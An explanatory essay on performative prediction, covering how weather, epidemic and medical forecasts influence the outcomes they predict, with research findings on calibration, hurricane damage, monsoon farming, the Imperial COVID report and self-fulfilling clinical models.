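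When a new case comes in, Perdomo's algorithm considers each possible forecast and adds up the past errors, y − p (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases that resemble the new one and had a forecast similar to the one being considered. If the total is positive for some forecasts and negative for others, the algorithm picks a forecast for which it is zero. If the total is positive even for a forecast of 1, it announces 1, and if the total is negative even for a forecast of 0, it announces 0. Whatever the outcome, the new error cannot push the accumulated errors further in the direction they already lean. After n cases, the final predictor makes a forecast for each new person using one of its n earlier forecasting rules, chosen at random.

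The guarantee requires the tests to vary smoothly with the forecast, but the response to the forecast can change abruptly. It therefore covers schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, a case that earlier convergence theorems excluded. With ten tests and 100,000 cases, Perdomo's bound puts the average error on every test below 0.04 with 95% probability.

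Suppose a predictor passes tests that include comparisons with a set of rival models. By these tests, the outcomes are indistinguishable from ones drawn from the predictor's own stated probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, the probabilities that outcomes are drawn from have the best expected score, so none of the rivals does noticeably better on this data. The predictor is therefore approximately stable, but it may be far from optimal.

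Perdomo demonstrates this with an event whose probability almost follows the forecast. After a forecast p, the event happens with probability

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5

No single forecast is correct, but suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 0.5 and announcing a very slightly higher number. The event happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and about 49% of the time after the second, so the two errors cancel. A test could detect the errors only by treating two almost identical forecasts quite differently, and a test that varies smoothly with the forecast can't do that once the gap between them is small enough.

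This forecaster therefore passes every smooth test, but its squared error is 0.25, just below the maximum performative risk of 0.2501, which a constant forecast of 0.49 would produce. Announcing 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, and announcing 1 would make it happen 99% of the time, so either forecast would have an error of only 0.01.

Few real events follow their forecasts this closely, so the example shows only what calibration can fail to rule out. It still shows that minimizing performative risk cannot replace deciding what should happen. If the event is a loan default, one optimal forecast leads to almost no defaults and the other leads almost every loan to default, yet both have the same error. Perdomo notes that developers could use a loss function that rewards a particular outcome instead of accuracy. They would then be openly giving the system a stake in the outcome,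 and would have to choose which outcome it favours.

### Changing the world and learning from it

Most of this theory concerns models that learn from everyone they affect, but organizations often try a model on a small group first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what an organization can learn from such a trial about everyone else when people in both groups may react to the predictions.

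Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation company that tests a new model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test group's behaviour makes the forecasts come true, while the wider population's behaviour makes them wrong. The trial would then look like a success, but the release would go badly. They prove upper limits on the error in the wider population, which depend on the size of the test group and the share of its members who changed their behaviour because of the forecasts.

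Rodemann and colleagues apply their results to German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres that predict who is likely to stay unemployed can offer those people training. If the training works, the predictions become less accurate. The more people a centre assigns to training because of its forecasts, the looser the guarantee about how the model will perform across the country. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. Their bounds cover the worst case, so a looser guarantee doesn't mean that accuracy fell. They also found, to their surprise, that retraining on data already distorted by earlier predictions can tighten the guarantee.

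A job centre might also want to know how its forecasts affected people. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) propose recording every forecast and using it as an additional feature when predicting the outcome. The resulting model can estimate what would have happened to the same person under a different forecast. But if a person's features fully determine the forecast, people with the same features always get the same forecast, and it is generally impossible to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features using the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify conditions under which the separation is possible, such as when forecasts come in a few discrete levels or contain some randomness. If a job centre added randomness, some people would get a training place, or miss out on one, by chance.

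## What do weather forecasts change, if not the weather?

A job centre that forecasts unemployment has to account for how its forecasts affect people's chances of finding work. A weather service doesn't have this problem with rain. Farmers, airlines and hospitals rely heavily on its forecasts to plan, but (leaving aside cloud seeding) the forecasts don't affect whether it rains.

Forecasts don't affect the chance of rain, q, so the response function is constant, with R(p) = q for every forecast p. Only the forecast p = q is correct, and a proper scoring rule gives it the best expected score. Deploying a new model doesn't change the weather, so the steering term is zero and a model can lower its error only by learning.

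This also lets meteorologists test a new model on past weather. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, researchers choosing a monsoon forecast for 2025 compared seven models over nearly 60 rainy seasons, starting in 1965. Farmers didn't see these forecasts at the time, but the rains would have been the same if they had. A bank's old loans are a less reliable test of a new credit model, because the interest rates the bank charged affected who defaulted.

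### Deaths, damage and harvests

How weather affects people can depend heavily on the forecast. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched US death records from 2005 to 2017 with the National Weather Service's day-ahead temperature forecasts, county by county. They estimated how deaths varied with the forecast error on days with the same actual temperature. The comparison is fair if the errors are close to random, which is plausible because forecasters have already used what they knew about the coming day.

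The table gives their estimates of the extra deaths per 100,000 people, over six days, for each additional degree Celsius of error. For comparison, about 2.2 people per 100,000 die on an average day.

| Forecast average temperature | Forecast too cold | Forecast too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0–15°C | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 15–30°C | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Above 30°C | 0.073 | 0.002 |

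Forecast errors are dangerous when the forecast is too mild, meaning too cool in hot weather or too warm in freezing weather. Exaggerated forecasts had no clear effect on deaths. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical error would save 2,200 lives a year. For hot days, the direction of the harmful error is less certain than the table suggests. When they controlled for the actual temperature more finely, the effect of forecasts that were too cold shrank and the effect of forecasts that were too hot grew, though the average of the two stayed the same.

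People's diaries and electricity use suggest how a forecast can affect deaths. When the forecast was above 30°C, each extra degree forecast cut leisure time by about 40 minutes and raised household electricity demand by 0.14%, again with the actual temperature held fixed. Shrader and colleagues think people may have been staying at home.

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. Federal spending on protective measures, such as evacuations and temporary levees, was higher where stronger winds were forecast. Compared with counties where forecast winds were below 5 metres per second, counties with forecasts above 30 received $36 million more, while those with forecasts of 20 to 25 received only $4 million more. The spending records have no dates, so some of this money may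 have been spent in response to the storm itself rather than to the forecast.

The damage estimates don't depend on those records. At the same actual wind speed and rainfall, a county suffered about $47 million more damage if the forecast wind speed had been 4 to 6 metres per second too low, and over $220 million more if it had been 8 to 10 too low. The larger error is enough to put a hurricane one or two categories too low on the five-point scale, but it occurred in only 1.7% of cases. Molina and Rudik calculate that forecasting improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm.

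Both American studies rely on errors that happened by chance. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, instead ran a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, an Indian state where farmers depend heavily on the monsoon. They offered farmers in some villages a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead, offered insurance against a late monsoon in others, and left the rest as a control group. The forecast was for an average arrival date, which was bad news for farmers who had expected the rains early and good news for those who had expected them late.

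Compared with similar farmers in the control villages, those who had expected an early monsoon planted 22% less land and harvested 25% less. Those who had expected a late one planted 21% more land and spent 31% more on farming. Their harvests were about 22% larger, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. So the same forecast led some farmers to plant less and others to plant more, depending on what they had expected before hearing it.

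A farmer who expects a poor season can save money by planting less and may earn more from other work, so a smaller harvest wasn't necessarily a loss. Across all farmers who received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%. The effect on farm profits was less encouraging. Floods that an arrival forecast could not have predicted hit the region in July, and they seem to have destroyed more of the crops of farmers who had planted more because of a favorable forecast.

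People don't always act on forecasts. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a review of trials like this one, describes farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra who received text messages about weather and market prices and did not change their behaviour.

### AI monsoon forecasts

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall statistics. That year the monsoon reached southern India early, advanced for about a week and then stalled for nearly three weeks. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation of the models, reports that the forecasts predicted this pause. The test on past seasons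 is better evidence of the models' accuracy than this success in one unusual year.

There is less evidence about what farmers did with the forecasts. According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, a news report on a minister's answer to parliament, 31–52% of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had adjusted their planting. These surveys had no comparison group, and some farmers would have changed their plans anyway. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, by PxD, the non-profit that helped to design the messages, describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 areas got voice calls as well as text messages, and those in 61 others got only text messages. This comparison can show what the calls added, but not how farmers would have fared without a forecast.

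The India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based system in May 2026. It issues probabilistic forecasts every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one union territory (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

That same week, the department forecast that the monsoon would reach the coast of Kerala by 26 May, and it arrived on 4 June. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) argue in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* that for farmers without irrigation, a gap like this can decide whether they get a crop or have to pay to sow again. The error is weak evidence about the forecasts for individual blocks, because the monsoon's arrival in Kerala is a poor guide to its timing elsewhere in India. Whatever harm it did to farmers, the error was easy to detect, because farmers who sow early in response to a forecast can't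 bring the rain forward and make the forecast look right.

The researchers who chose the 2025 models took farmers' needs into account. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that developers usually train AI weather models to minimize errors averaged over the whole globe, so the researchers instead compared how well the models predicted the monsoon's local arrival. This based the selection on what mattered to farmers without giving the system a stake in the outcome, because no model could affect the rainfall it was judged on.

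Suppose the ministry instead kept whichever model led to the largest harvests. In Telangana, farmers planted more when the forecast predicted an earlier monsoon than they had expected. The ministry might therefore keep a model that predicted early monsoons too often over a more accurate one, in a year when extra planting happened to increase the harvest. A model's selection would then depend on harvests, which its forecasts can affect, even though they still can't affect the rain.

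### Overstating the chance of rain

Forecasters can't affect the weather, but they may still shade their forecasts to avoid complaints. People tend to complain more about getting soaked after a forecast of sunshine than about carrying an umbrella for nothing. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months with the rain that fell, and found that when the channel forecast a low chance of rain, it rained even less often than forecast. Nate Silver, in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), writes that it rained only about 5% of the time when the channel forecast a 20% chance, and attributes the bias to viewers' greater annoyance at unexpected rain.

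A scoring rule can reproduce this bias. Suppose a service minimizes squared error but counts an error on a rainy day w times as heavily as one on a dry day. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected penalty for announcing p is

wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 1, the best announcement is q, the true chance. With w = 5, the rule is no longer proper. If the true chance is 5%, the best announcement is about 21%, close to the figure in Silver's account.

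This service gains from forecasting rain, not from rain itself. Anyone with a few years of records can see the bias and learn to read 20% as 5%. Exaggerated forecasts of bank runs would be harder to correct for, because they might cause some of the extra runs they predicted. A weather service could publish its actual estimate of 5% and let people who hate getting wet carry an umbrella at that level of risk.

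Shrader and colleagues note that modern temperature forecasts typically don't have a bias like this. Their results also don't support exaggerating heat to keep people safe, since forecasts that were too hot didn't reduce deaths. Those forecasts were honest mistakes by a service that people had reason to trust, and regular exaggeration might do worse once people noticed it.

### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

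The evidence on whether less accurate forecasts save fewer lives is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Shrader and colleagues found a similar pattern for temperature, where forecasts had less effect on deaths in counties where they were usually less accurate, although the county estimates were noisy.

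By contrast, *"Cry Wolf" Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People's beliefs about how often tornado warnings were false also didn't match their county's record. False alarms seem unlikely to make people complacent if they don't know how many there have been. But people's survey answers may differ from what they do, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that the casualty study didn't account for.

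*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which volunteers used forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Adding a probability to the forecast made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. If this holds outside the laboratory, a weather service may gain more trust by stating its uncertainty than by issuing slightly fewer warnings.

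Whichever side is right, a loss of trust can make the next tornado deadlier because fewer people rely on the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

### Forecasting damage instead of wind

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of damage, deaths or electricity demand can change the outcomes they predict, because those outcomes depend on how people prepare. A damage model trained on past hurricanes uses data from counties that had already evacuated people and built levees in response to wind forecasts. Molina and Rudik's results show that predicting the damage requires both the wind speed and the forecast people saw.

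A weather service can measure the effect of its forecasts without adding randomness to them, because instruments record the actual wind and the forecast's error varies each time. A job centre might have to add the randomness itself.

The effect of forecasts varies a lot in size. Shrader and colleagues found that one more day a month with a forecast above 30°C raised household electricity demand by 1.2%, about a tenth of the effect of one more day that was actually that hot. A company that forecasts demand could ignore the forecast's effect and still do fairly well. Ignoring it would be a serious mistake for hurricanes, where a bad underestimate can add $220 million to a county's damage.

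People also react to a published damage forecast, just as the wheat farmers reacted to a published price forecast. Suppose an official announces that a hurricane will cause $400 million of damage in a county, and it causes $300 million.

An official can check a wind forecast as soon as the storm has passed. But if the damage forecast was too high, the model may have been poor or the warning may have led people to prevent some of the damage, and the official can't tell which from the damage total alone. Epidemic forecasters have the same problem, but they lack a separate measurement, like wind speed, that people's reactions don't change.

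## How do epidemic forecasts alter epidemics?

Unlike a rain forecast, an epidemic forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because infectious diseases spread when people meet and a forecast can lead them to meet less often.

### A forecast inside the model

The standard SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. Removed people have recovered and are immune, or have died. If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then in each unit of time

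- new infections equal the contact rate × S × I
- removals equal the removal rate × I

Infections grow as long as there are more new infections than removals. They peak when so few susceptible people are left that the two are equal. The contact rate divided by the removal rate is R₀, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. If the contact rate never changes, the share of the population infected at the peak is

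peak = 1 − (1 + ln R₀) / R₀

In the basic model the contact rate is constant, so people carry on as usual however bad things get. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, added an equation that lets it change. Their contact rate starts at 1 and moves towards a target at a speed r. With their parameters, the target is

target = 1 − 0.8x²

where x is the infected share that people are reacting to. In one version x is the share infected now, and in the other it is the forecast peak. The removal rate is 0.1, so R₀ is 10 at the start and the peak would be 67% if nobody reacted.

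The peak fell by about 8%, to roughly 62% of the population, when people reacted quickly to current infections, and by about 12%, to roughly 59%, when they reacted to the forecast. The forecast helped more because it gave people a reason to act early. With 10% of the population infected, people who look only at current infections reduce their contacts by less than 1%, while a forecast peak of 67% leads to a large reduction on the first day.

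How quickly people reacted also mattered. An infection lasts 10 time units on average in this model. If people took longer than about 10 units to react to current infections, the peak barely changed. If they reacted to the forecast instead, they could take 10 units and still get most of the benefit.

The 12% figure follows from the fixed point of this model. If the forecaster announced 67% once and people adjusted to it, the contact rate would fall to 0.64 and the peak would be 55%. But Record and Pershing's forecaster keeps updating the forecast as the contact rate changes. The forecast falls, people relax a little, and the forecast settles at 59%, which matches the resulting peak. As with the wheat farmers, a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome, so only one forecast can come true.

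Record and Pershing also multiplied the forecast by a constant between 0.4 and 1.6 to test the effects of an inaccurate forecast. The table shows what their equations imply if people react almost at once.

| Forecaster | Announced peak | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|
| Understates (× 0.4) | 26% | 66% |
| Accurate | 59% | 59% |
| Overstates (× 1.6) | 78% | 49% |

The overstated forecast is wrong by 29 percentage points, yet it leads to the lowest peak. Record and Pershing note that this raises an ethical question about whether to publish the accurate forecast, and that exaggeration could reduce trust in forecasters over a series of forecasts.

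These results come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how people react. Under the target equation, a worse forecast always reduces contacts, and the model includes no downside to having fewer contacts. It also assumes that people react to a forecast of 59% as strongly as they would if 59% of the population were already ill, which seems to overestimate the influence of forecasts. Record and Pershing support the shape of the response with data showing that governments tended to impose stricter measures when infections were higher, but these data don't show how anyone responds to forecasts.

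### The Imperial College report

The best-known real case is *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), a report that Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. The researchers adapted an influenza model that simulates individuals meeting at home, school, work and elsewhere. They predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Even with milder measures like those Britain was then pursuing, they predicted at least 250,000 British deaths and demand for eight times the available critical care beds. They concluded that suppressing the epidemic was the only viable strategy.

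van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, describe three routes by which the report may have changed events:

1. It may have changed the advice scientists gave. The government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, had been offering ministers a range of options. It discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it made a single firm recommendation, to close schools.
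2. It influenced government policy. Britain changed its strategy on the day the report came out and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days.
3. It may have changed what individuals did, apart from any rules. A rule that lets a household meet one other person allows someone to see a different friend every night or the same friend each time, and people who have seen an alarming graph may choose the second.

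van Basshuysen and colleagues consider the first two well documented and the third more speculative. The third is also the hardest for modellers to deal with. One of the most influential numbers in the Imperial model is how far social distancing reduces contacts, and that depends partly on how frightened people are, which may depend on the model's own results.

### The report or the virus?

The timing suggests the report mattered to policy, but the government had already received similar warnings. According to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*, the government's committee of epidemic modellers warned on 2 March of more than 500,000 deaths. Channel 4 News (2020) obtained a paper dated 9 March in which Steven Riley, also of Imperial College, urged a lockdown and estimated that the existing strategy would lead to 1.7 million deaths. Neither warning had an immediate effect, so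 the size of the predicted death toll can't fully explain what happened on 16 March.

The report's presentation may have helped. It plotted demand for critical care beds on the same graph as the number available, and van Basshuysen and colleagues cite a suggestion that some SAGE members had not grasped the size of the gap until they saw the graph. But information about the virus was also changing. The BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, reported the UK Covid inquiry's finding that on 12 March scientists had not advised a change of policy because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. Record and Pershing note that Britain and the United States took significant national action only after the projections had appeared and signs of the epidemic were widespread.

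The evidence about individuals is weaker. Studies found that people in many parts of the United States cut their contacts before any rule required it, so official orders were not the only cause. But these people could have been reacting to news of hospitals filling up rather than to forecasts. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that reactions to a model are hard to distinguish from reactions to the current number of cases, because people may not know whether the figures they hear come from a model.

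The temperature study described earlier avoided a similar problem by comparing days with the same weather but different forecasts. An equivalent study here would compare places with the same number of infections but different published forecasts. The evidence on the Imperial report mostly shows the order of events during a fortnight when the forecasts and the visible epidemic were both getting worse. It is reasonable to conclude that modelling contributed to the change in British policy, but not to estimate how many infections this one report prevented.

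### A failed forecast or a successful warning?

Far fewer than 510,000 people died in Britain's first wave. Critics took this as evidence that the model was too pessimistic, but its defenders could reply that the warning had worked. As with the hurricane damage forecast, the death toll alone can't show who is right.

The report's defenders have a good argument, since the figure of 510,000 deaths was conditional on nobody acting, and people did act. Van Basshuysen and colleagues point out that a conditional projection isn't self-defeating, because it doesn't predict what happens if the condition fails. The report influenced which of its scenarios came closest to reality, without making any of them wrong. A fairer test is to compare the actual deaths with the scenario closest to the policies Britain adopted.

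Unless it is tested, the claim that people heeded a forecast could excuse any forecast that was too high. Sweden offers a partial test. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* (Olofsson, 2025) describes how Swedish researchers fitted an Imperial-type model to Sweden in April 2020. They predicted 96,000 deaths by 1 July, or 40,000 if the country quickly imposed a lockdown. The Public Health Agency thought that such models relied on uncertain and rather extreme assumptions, and Sweden did not lock down. By the week of 1 July, 5,689 people had died.

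Swedes kept their distance voluntarily, so the outcome was not a clean test of the 96,000 figure. But the death toll was about a seventh of what the researchers had predicted *with* a lockdown. To explain the whole gap, voluntary caution would have had to save far more lives than the model expected a lockdown to save. It is much more likely that the model was badly wrong about Sweden. Olofsson notes that most projections that spring, including ones the agency relied on, wrongly expected one big wave that would fade by summer. The later waves can't be explained by people having taken a warning too seriously.

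The opposite mistake, treating a heeded warning as a failed forecast, can also do damage. In autumn 2020 SAGE called for a short lockdown in England, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the spring projections' reputation for pessimism may have contributed to the refusal.

People's responses to forecasts could also distort how officials choose models. Suppose each region of a country used the same model under a different name, and the health ministry kept whichever version had come closest to its region's death toll. Where people heeded the warning, deaths would fall below the forecast, so that version would look less accurate than an identical one in a region that ignored it. The ministry's choice would then favour versions whose warnings had failed to save people, even though nobody intended this. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest judging models on their effects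 as well as their accuracy, but only after the fact. Whether modellers may aim for such effects is a separate dispute.

### Projections instead of forecasts

One remedy is to assume what people will do instead of predicting it. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) distinguish forecasts, which predict what will happen, from scenario projections, which predict what would happen if certain conditions held. In each round, the hub asked four to nine teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same scenarios. Most rounds had four scenarios, combining two assumptions about, say, vaccine uptake with two about a new variant. The hub released 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022.

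A projection can be wrong because its scenario never happened or because the model was poor, so Howerton and colleagues checked the two separately. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant arrived. The researchers excluded later weeks and the less realistic scenarios, then judged the models on the remaining 31% of projected weeks.

The combined projections did fairly well in those weeks. Their error score was 46% lower for cases and 58% lower for deaths than that of a naive model, which assumed that numbers would stay the same. Compared with ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use much more recent data, their error score was about 50% higher for cases and twice as high for deaths. Across all locations and rounds, the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained about 79%, compared with about 40% for a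 typical single model. The projections were worst at predicting increases, which health officials most need to know about, and predicted only 24% of the periods when numbers rose.

When researchers choose the realistic scenarios afterwards, a team could still excuse a poor projection by saying that its scenario didn't happen. Howerton and colleagues limited this problem by basing their choice on data about variants and vaccination, not on the accuracy of the projections. If the models were sound, projections for the most realistic scenarios should have had the lowest errors. They did in 57% of comparisons. In the other 43%, a less realistic scenario did better or the models did best in weeks that the researchers had excluded, so some projections were accurate even though their assumptions were wrong.

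Scenarios also leave part of the original problem unsolved. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check the hub's assumptions about distancing rules and similar measures, which are among the conditions that a frightening projection is most likely to change. Specifying the rules also doesn't determine how people behave under them. The Imperial report's scenarios specified policies, but not what people would do voluntarily. Howerton and colleagues think the hub missed the size and timing of the 2021 Delta wave partly because people changed their behaviour when cases dipped in early summer.

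### Models that include people's reactions

The other remedy is to include people's reactions in the model, as the economists of 1954 did with prices. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, analysed 490,210 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 61 models in the American government's collection. Many of these models did no better than assuming that deaths would stay at their latest level. Rahmandad and colleagues think people's reactions explain why this crude rule did so well. When deaths rise, people become cautious and the disease spreads more slowly, and when deaths fall, they relax and it spreads faster. Each infected person therefore tends to infect about one other, which keeps the numbers fairly level.

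They then built a simple model in which transmission falls as the recent death rate rises. For forecasts more than five weeks ahead, it ranked second among all the models. When they removed only the reaction to deaths, the model did worse than most of the others. They built it with hindsight, so its ranking probably overstates how well it would have forecast in real time. Comparing the two versions is more informative because both had the benefit of hindsight.

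*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compares three ways of including behaviour in epidemic models. It uses each to forecast weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead during the first COVID-19 wave in nine places, including London and Jakarta. It reports each model's error relative to that of a baseline that always repeats the latest figure, so a relative error below 1 means the model was more accurate than the baseline.

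| How the model represents behaviour | Median relative error | Forecasts that beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| People move into a cautious group as reported deaths rise, and can move back | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Contacts follow Google's data on people's movements, held at the latest value for future weeks | 0.67 | 60% |
| The infection rate falls as recent and total reported deaths rise | 0.83 | 58% |

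The cautious-group model did best overall without any data on movement, but the model based on Google's data had the lowest median error in six of the nine places. All three models include behaviour in some form, so the table doesn't show how leaving it out affects a model's accuracy. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for the first wave in 20 American locations, using fits to past deaths rather than forecasts. Models in which deaths reduced transmission fitted the data better in at least 18 of them. Models with constant transmission, which ignore people's reactions, underestimated R₀, typically by about 1.3, but still overestimated the share of people who would catch the virus, typically by about three percentage points.

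A model can forecast well without showing how many deaths people prevented by reacting. Gozzi and colleagues compared three models that reproduced the same wave of deaths in Santiago de Chile, but R₀ was 4.2 in the model that used Google's data and about 1.8 in the other two. In a simple SIR model, an R₀ of 4.2 means that about 98% of people would eventually catch the virus if nobody reacted, and an R₀ of 1.8 means about 73%. Someone judging whether a dire projection for Santiago was wrong, or didn't come true because people heeded it, would therefore get a different answer depending on the model they used.

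These models also represent reactions to deaths, not to forecasts. In 2020 deaths and forecasts usually rose and fell together, so a model fitted to deaths could include some of the effect of forecasts but attribute it to deaths. It would go wrong if a forecaster published an unusually alarming forecast while deaths were still low, as the Imperial team did. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) comes a little closer to representing reactions to forecasts. It uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to estimate how people will change their contacts, and beyond the first week these estimates rely on the epidemic model's own projections of hospital admissions. But the projections stand in for admissions that people will see later, not for a forecast that people read.

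Modellers also need time to learn how people react. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (Osi and Ghaffarzadegan, 2024) tested this on simulated epidemics whose true parameters were known. With data from only the first wave, estimates of people's reactions were biased even when the data were accurate and the model was well specified, because people react to a change in risk with a long delay. When the Imperial team published its report in March 2020, Britain's first wave had barely begun.

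## Can an accurate prediction harm the people it is about?

People decide for themselves how to react to an epidemic forecast, but in medicine a written rule often turns a forecast about one patient into a decision. For example, a clinic might prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to everyone whose predicted risk of a heart attack is above 10%. A patient's estimate can then rise from 2% to 9% without affecting their care, while a rise from 9% to 11% means the clinic prescribes the drugs. As Zezulka and Genin point out in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, large errors can therefore be harmless and small errors near the cut-off serious.

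Some rules instead reserve treatment for patients who are likely to do well. Hospitals may do this when a treatment is scarce, as ventilators can be in a pandemic, or hard on the patient. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile.

### Better accuracy, more deaths

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The therapy has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to keep treating those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing.

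Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre now withholds the therapy from the patients it would help and gives it to patients it doesn't help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients of each kind.

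| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survivors out of 200 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 60% | 20% | 80 | 0.71 |

The AUC measures discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. For a model with only two possible estimates, it equals the average of the share of survivors who had the higher estimate and the share of patients who died who had the lower one. When everyone gets radiotherapy, both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new rule, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours (75%) and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones (67%), so the AUC rises to 0.71.

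Twenty more people die, yet the model does better on the usual check. Its Brier score also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22, even though its estimate of 40% for fast tumours is now far too high. Those patients' deaths have become easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it.

The centre trained the model once, on old records, so these deaths did not shape it. If the centre instead tried several models and kept the one with the highest AUC in use, deaths that raised a model's AUC would make the centre more likely to keep that model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI after its release focuses mostly on predictive performance.

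### When does the AUC rise?

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling, for a given threshold, if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This is a statement about ranking, so a model can be self-fulfilling in this sense even if its estimates are wrong. They call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than before deployment. Their main theorem, that a model can be both, makes three assumptions:

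- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, they treat one of two groups and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group. In the radiotherapy example, withdrawing an effective treatment from patients with fast tumours means fewer of them survive, so patients with slow tumours make up a larger share of survivors. More patients with fast tumours die, so they make up a larger share of deaths. The AUC rises because it is made up of these two shares.

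The model is harmful if doctors using it withdraw a treatment that helped or introduce one that hurts. The theorem holds no matter how accurate the model was on old records, so good results in a validation study don't guarantee that a treatment rule based on the model is safe.

The change in AUC can still show whether deployment did harm, provided one knows what the model predicts and what doctors did before.

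| Rule based on the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

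The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart. Since only one group's treatment changes, a rise means that either the group with the better outlook does even better or the group with the worse outlook does even worse. Which of these happens depends on the earlier practice.

A model's AUC can fall because doctors used its predictions to help patients. Suppose that without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. If doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their heart attacks, the AUC falls to 0.60. A hospital that abandoned the model because of its lower AUC might also stop giving the drug to the patients who were benefiting from it.

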